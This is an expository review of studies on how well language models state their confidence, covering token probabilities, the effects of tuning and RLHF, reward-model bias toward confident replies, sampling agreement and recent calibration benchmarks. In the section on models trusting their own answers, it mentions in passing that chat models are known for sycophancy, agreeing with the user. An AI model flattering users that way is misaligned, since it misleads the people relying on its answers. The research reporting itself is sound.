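Open models allow a more direct test, because researchers can read the probability of an answer's tokens. But that probability depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026) measured this effect in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They tested five open tuned models, with seven to nine billion parameters, on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, for a total of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model gave an answer and stated a probability under Tian and colleagues' one-guess prompt.

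Kim and Kang then changed only the text before each answer when they measured its token probability, keeping the answer, its stated confidence and the verdict on its correctness the same. In one condition, this text was the bare question and the word "Answer:". In another, it was the full prompt that had produced the answer. They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities to avoid penalising long answers.

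| Averages over 20 settings | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The average token probability of the same answers rose from 0.15 after the bare question to 0.73 after the original prompt. A tuned model given only a question probably tends to begin a full sentence, so a two-word answer gets little probability. Kim and Kang's other tests fit this explanation, since most of the change in ranking appeared as soon as they told the model to give only a short guess.

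The two averages for token ECE are almost identical because large changes in both directions cancel out. After the bare question, token probabilities were usually too low, which hurt calibration less on hard datasets. After the original prompt, they were always too high, which hurt it less on easy ones. In 8 of the 20 settings, whether stated confidence or token probability had the lower ECE depended on which text was used. On average, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability measured after the bare question, but worse than token probability measured after the original prompt.

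Kim and Kang argue that someone who wants a model to decide whether to give its own answer should read the token probability under the prompt that produced the answer. This seems right, because that prompt is the one in use and token probability ranked answers best under it. In the most relevant comparison, then, token probability beat stated confidence on both measures on average. The claim that stated confidence beats token probability is therefore incomplete without a description of how the researchers read the token probability. The result doesn't overturn the 2023 figures, which came from mostly larger models and a baseline with no token probabilities to re-measure.

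### The same question before and after tuning

If asking a model for its confidence avoids the damage from tuning, a tuned model should state its confidence about as accurately as its base version. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made this comparison with six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They showed each model an MMLU question and one of its four options, asked how confident it was that the option was correct, and repeated this for the other three.

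They collected confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they mapped to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. They ran the tuned models both with plain text and with the chat format, which separates the user's turns from the model's. The table shows the average ECE over the six models.

| Version of the model | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
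|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, plain text | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, chat format, answer in the model's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned, chat format, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

These figures aren't comparable with those of Tian et al., who scored only the answer a model chose. In this test the models judged every option, and three quarters of the options were wrong. A model that always said "85%" would have an ECE of 0.60, however many questions it could answer correctly.

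Comparisons within the table are still informative. Tuning made stated percentages less calibrated for all six models, so asking for a percentage did not avoid the loss of calibration. Percentages also had a higher ECE than P(True) for every model in every version. For the tuned Llama 3.1 70B in the chat format, ECE was 0.414 for percentages and 0.113 for P(True). The P(True) prompt is nearly the same question as the percentage prompt, so the model's probabilities contained better calibrated information than the number it wrote.

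Tao and colleagues report the opposite effect of tuning, with the tuned Qwen3 models better calibrated than the base versions on all three of their measures. But they used a quite different method. They scored one answer per question, had the models reason briefly first, took token probability over the whole response, and excluded replies in the wrong format. Neither study tests which of these differences matters, so the disagreement is still unexplained, but it's a reason not to assume that every tuning recipe makes stated confidence less calibrated.

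### Trusting an answer because it is one's own

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the answer appears in the model's own turn, as in an ordinary chat, or in the user's message. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer to the user's message, average confidence fell by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8 to 22 points. The drop is surprising because chat models are known for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which would predict higher confidence in the user's answers.

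Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting the answer in the user's turn when asking a model for its confidence, which is easy and needs no training. The method had an unfair advantage in the main test, because most of the options were wrong and anything that lowers confidence in every option will then lower ECE. But it also reduced the ECE of stated percentages when the models judged a single answer to an open question, by 15 points on MMLU and 6 on TruthfulQA. It is less clear whether the method helps users find wrong answers, since the models gave broadly similar confidence to right and wrong options whichever turn the answer was in.

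Kim and Kang found a related bias that moving the answer would not necessarily remove. They put various answers where the model's own guess would go, without saying who had written them, and had the model state a probability. On questions the model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about 4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. Over all the questions for which they had a plausible wrong answer from another model, the model gave the correct answer only 6 points more confidence than that wrong answer on average. It gave both answers the same figure in 46% of these pairs and gave the wrong answer a higher one in 22%.

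## Persistent overconfidence: Xiong et al. and what has been found since

Short factual questions like those in Tian et al. mostly test what a model remembers. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong, Hu and colleagues asked models to state their confidence on harder tasks, including mathematics word problems, date calculations, professional law and business ethics. They posted the study a month after Tian et al. and published it at the ICLR conference in 2024. The 2023 version covers eight datasets and four models: OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters.

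In the simplest test, each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 without explaining its reasoning. The table shows averages over the eight datasets.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

The models mostly stated confidence in multiples of five between 80% and 100%, whether their answers were right or wrong. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating people, who also favour multiples of five, especially 95%, when they write about their confidence. Telling GPT-3.5 that it was "a cautious GPT" rather than a confident one made almost no difference to its ECE, which was 0.281 with the cautious prompt and 0.274 with the confident one.

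On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, GPT-4 had a poor ECE (0.310) but a good AUROC (0.81) when it answered without explaining its reasoning. Its confidence was too high overall, but it still tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

The reverse happened when GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step before answering. Its accuracy rose from 28% to 80% and its ECE improved from 0.66 to 0.10, but its AUROC worsened from 0.65 to 0.55. ECE improved because accuracy rose close to the model's stated confidence, which hardly changed.

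### Sampling agreement as a remedy

Xiong and colleagues got better results by ignoring the model's stated confidence. They had GPT-3.5 work through each question five more times and measured how often it reached its original answer. The table compares this rate with the confidence GPT-3.5 stated after reasoning once.

| Dataset | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
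| GSM8K | 0.101 | 0.063 | 0.548 | 0.927 |
| Date calculations | 0.234 | 0.170 | 0.574 | 0.668 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 0.220 | 0.233 | 0.598 | 0.608 |
| Professional law | 0.397 | 0.260 | 0.522 | 0.656 |
| Business ethics | 0.300 | 0.207 | 0.560 | 0.790 |

The gain on GSM8K is very large, probably because mistaken calculations tend to reach different numbers, while correct ones all reach the same number. The method barely helped on StrategyQA, where the questions are yes-or-no, so two mistaken attempts always agree. It can't do much about a mistake that the model makes every time, which may be why it also left many errors undetected on law questions.

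With five samples, agreement can only be a multiple of 20%, so Xiong and colleagues also asked for a stated confidence with each sample to get finer distinctions. A sample that agrees with the original answer scores the average of the two stated confidences, and a sample that disagrees scores 1 minus its own stated confidence. The final confidence is the average score. For example, if the original answer comes with 90% confidence, three samples agree at 90%, and two disagree at 80%, the final confidence is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2) ÷ 5, or 62%. Over the five datasets, adding stated confidences reduced average ECE from 0.187 to 0.148 but raised AUROC only from 0.730 to 0.745. The stated confidences therefore added a little information, but most of the ability to pick out errors came from agreement.

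In another version of the method, the researchers replaced randomness with a false hint added to the question, such as a claim that a teacher had given a different answer, and counted how often GPT-3.5 kept its original answer. Calibration was about as good, with an average ECE of 0.173, but ranking was slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.696.

Later studies have also favoured sampling agreement. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (2024) reports that sampling agreement had lower calibration error than existing post-hoc calibration methods across eleven models and nine reasoning datasets. Drawing more samples improved calibration, while instruction tuning made calibration harder.

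The largest test so far is by Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and applied four measures of confidence to them: stated confidence, P(True), a measure built from token probabilities, and agreement among ten samples. Only agreement among samples was well calibrated. In instruction-tuned models, they found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss.

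Sampling may work where token probabilities fail because it introduces randomness before the model reaches an answer. Müller and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option when they had to choose a letter, so the probabilities at that step carry little information. Ten separate attempts at the reasoning can still reach different conclusions. However, this requires generating ten long answers for every question, which matters more for a busy chatbot than for a researcher checking a few important results.

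### How this fits with Tian et al.

The two 2023 studies seem to contradict each other. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence beat their baseline, sampling agreement, while Xiong and colleagues present sampling agreement as the solution to poorly calibrated stated confidence.

The tasks explain much of this. A model that remembers a false fact can repeat it ten times, so agreement among short answers may be weak evidence that they are right. When the model has to work through a problem again for each sample, agreement is a real check on its reasoning. The studies also emphasise different measures. Tian et al. found their clearest gains in calibration, while Xiong et al. found that sampling agreement had its largest advantage in AUROC.

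The two papers differ less in their figures for a simple request than in their conclusions. When asked for one guess, ChatGPT had an ECE of 0.234 and 0.389 on Tian and colleagues' two harder datasets, which is within the range of 0.224 to 0.660 that Xiong and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. Tian and colleagues got most of their better figures by asking for several guesses, which was also the best prompt for GPT-3.5 in Xiong and colleagues' tests.

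It is less clear whether that prompt gives better calibration than sampling agreement. Xiong and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.246 for the prompt in their main results, but their appendix gives much lower figures for two of the five datasets. Using those figures lowers the average to 0.178, slightly better than the 0.187 for sampling agreement. The prompt's AUROC is about 0.65 on either set of figures, well below the 0.73 for sampling agreement. Both studies are compatible with the view that a good prompt can bring a model's average confidence closer to its accuracy but helps much less in distinguishing its correct answers from its mistakes.

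### Does RLHF inflate stated confidence?

None of this shows that RLHF causes the overconfidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tests this more directly by comparing models before and after preference training and examining the reward models used in that training.

The researchers first asked two open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions, before and after preference training. One was a Llama 3 model trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm for RLHF), and the other was a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO. Both models gave a fairly wide range of ratings before the training and mostly high ones afterwards.

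Next, they took about 3,000 pairs of good and bad replies from RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better reply. They attached a random confidence to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM. When only the confidence differed, ArmoRM preferred high confidence 2,884 times to 89 for good replies, and 2,598 times to 374 for bad ones. It chose the good reply over the bad one 92% of the time when neither stated a confidence, but only 41% of the time when the good reply had low confidence and the bad one had high confidence.

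But the bias varies a good deal. The Tulu model, which can also act as a reward model, preferred high confidence only about 59% of the time.

Human raters may be part of the cause. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined preference datasets used in this kind of training and found that raters were biased against texts that expressed uncertainty. A reward model trained on their ratings could therefore learn to prefer confident language. But ordinary preference data seldom contains confidence figures, so ArmoRM probably generalised its preference for "9" over "2" from other signs of assurance.

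### Correcting the reward

To remove the bias, the researchers trained reward models further on replies with high and low confidence attached. For each pair of a good and a bad reply, they minimised

loss = −ln σ(R(good, high) − R(good, low)) − ln σ(R(bad, low) − R(bad, high))

Here R is the reward and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the reward model gives higher rewards to high confidence on good replies and to low confidence on bad ones. The training needs no new labels because it treats the reply that people preferred as the good one, although people sometimes prefer a wrong answer.

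The correction only partly worked. The reward model for Llama 3 gave higher scores to high confidence on 94% of the bad replies before the correction and on 38% afterwards.

The researchers then trained Llama 3 with the corrected reward model and compared it with a copy trained on the same prompts using the original reward model. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, ECE fell by 6.44 points, from 0.255 to 0.191, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. Because the model was overconfident, the accuracy gain alone would have reduced ECE by nearly three points. AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.55, so the model's confidence was still almost useless for finding wrong answers.

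Another method leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses it. The researchers remove the confidence figure from the reply, obtain a reward r for what remains, and compute

final reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a reply scores one point above average, full confidence adds a point and zero confidence subtracts one, and for a reply one point below average it is the other way round. This brought Llama's ECE on GSM8K down further, to 0.155, with an AUROC of 0.56.

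Adding the same preferences to DPO gave the best ranking result. For a Mistral model on GSM8K, it raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72 and lowered ECE from 0.418 to 0.189. More training on the same replies without confidence figures helped much less, giving an AUROC of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.346.

### Overconfidence before preference training

The results in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* also suggest that RLHF is only part of the explanation. ECE rose in only 11 of the 24 comparisons between ordinary PPO and the supervised model it started from, although the paper says that PPO made calibration worse. Accuracy usually improved, so the change in ECE understates the increase in confidence, but confidence often had little room to rise. On GSM8K with reasoning, the supervised Llama model had an accuracy of 55% and an ECE of 0.437, which imply an average confidence of about 98% before any preference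 training.

The biased reward model worsened Llama's calibration when training included requests for confidence. The researchers added such requests to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the original reward model. On professional questions, Llama's ECE after reasoning was 0.55, compared with 0.43 after PPO without the requests and 0.46 before PPO. The same change made almost no difference for Mistral. A biased reward model can therefore raise stated confidence considerably, but the size of the effect seems to depend on the model and on whether training includes requests for confidence.

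The GPT-3 model that Xiong and colleagues tested was probably one of the tuned versions OpenAI released, not the original base model, so its poor scores add little evidence of another cause. They don't say which version they used. They cite the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, but their model solved 52% of the GSM8K problems when it reasoned step by step, which is probably too many for the base model.

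The supervised Llama model is better evidence, and so are the base models in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison, which stated badly calibrated percentages before any tuning. Imitation of confident human writing could explain both results. RLHF then seems to strengthen a tendency that models already have.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Newer models are sometimes underconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, but mostly underconfident on easier science trivia and reading comprehension questions.

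Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s. Noise alone can explain it. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does as questions get harder or easier, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

Hard and easy questions usually differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, a test that changes only the difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and the age they have reached. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US government life tables give the true probability for any guess. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

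Reasoning models did far better than ordinary chat models on this test:

| LifeEval average | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Increase in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Share of figures that were multiples of five | 61% | 91% |

The third row gives the slope of a line relating overconfidence to difficulty. If a model always made the best possible guess and never changed its confidence, the slope would be 1. Claude Haiku 3, released in 2024, had a slope of 0.996, so it hardly adjusted its confidence. DeepSeek-R1's slope was 0.05. Life expectancy is an unusually favourable subject, since a model can estimate the probability from population statistics and doesn't need to judge whether it has made a mistake. Still, the strong reasoning models clearly adjusted their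 stated confidence to the difficulty of the question.

The hard-easy effect also helps in interpreting the 2023 results. Without reasoning, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.66 on GSM8K, where it got 28% of the problems right, but 0.23 on business ethics, where it got 67% right. A stronger model often looks better calibrated on the same test simply because the test is easier for it.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

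ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are precise calculations, and another ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The prompt explains that 25 means a random guess among the four options.

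Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%.

This baseline is harder to beat than it sounds, because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Random guesses are usually wrong, so their outcomes are fairly predictable, and stating 25% confidence incurs only a small penalty. A model with accuracy a that states a every time is perfectly calibrated but scores a(1 − a). The fourth column below gives this figure for comparison.

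| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

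Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on the Brier score, but accuracy contributed more to Gemini's result, while Claude's depended more on giving lower confidence to doubtful answers. By the same comparison, the human volunteer judged their own answers better than either model did. Of the five models that scored worse than calibrated guessing, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence for every answer, and Claude Opus 4.1 did better than it would have by that method.

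The mixture of questions probably made it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model can score well by stating high confidence on calculations, which were easy for nearly all the models, and 25% on questions about kiosks. It can do so without detecting errors in its own arithmetic, which users would often most like to know about. On the unknowable questions, models generally stated about 25% and were if anything underconfident, since they guessed right more often than that.

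Flash-Lite came from Google's latest generation but did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models, and most of the confidence figures it stated were either near 25% or above 80%. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but was 0.121 at the high one. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested only one volunteer and 200 questions, so small differences mean little, and developers have since released stronger models. But Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence, and its answers were more often right when it stated a higher figure, which was not true of most models in 2023.
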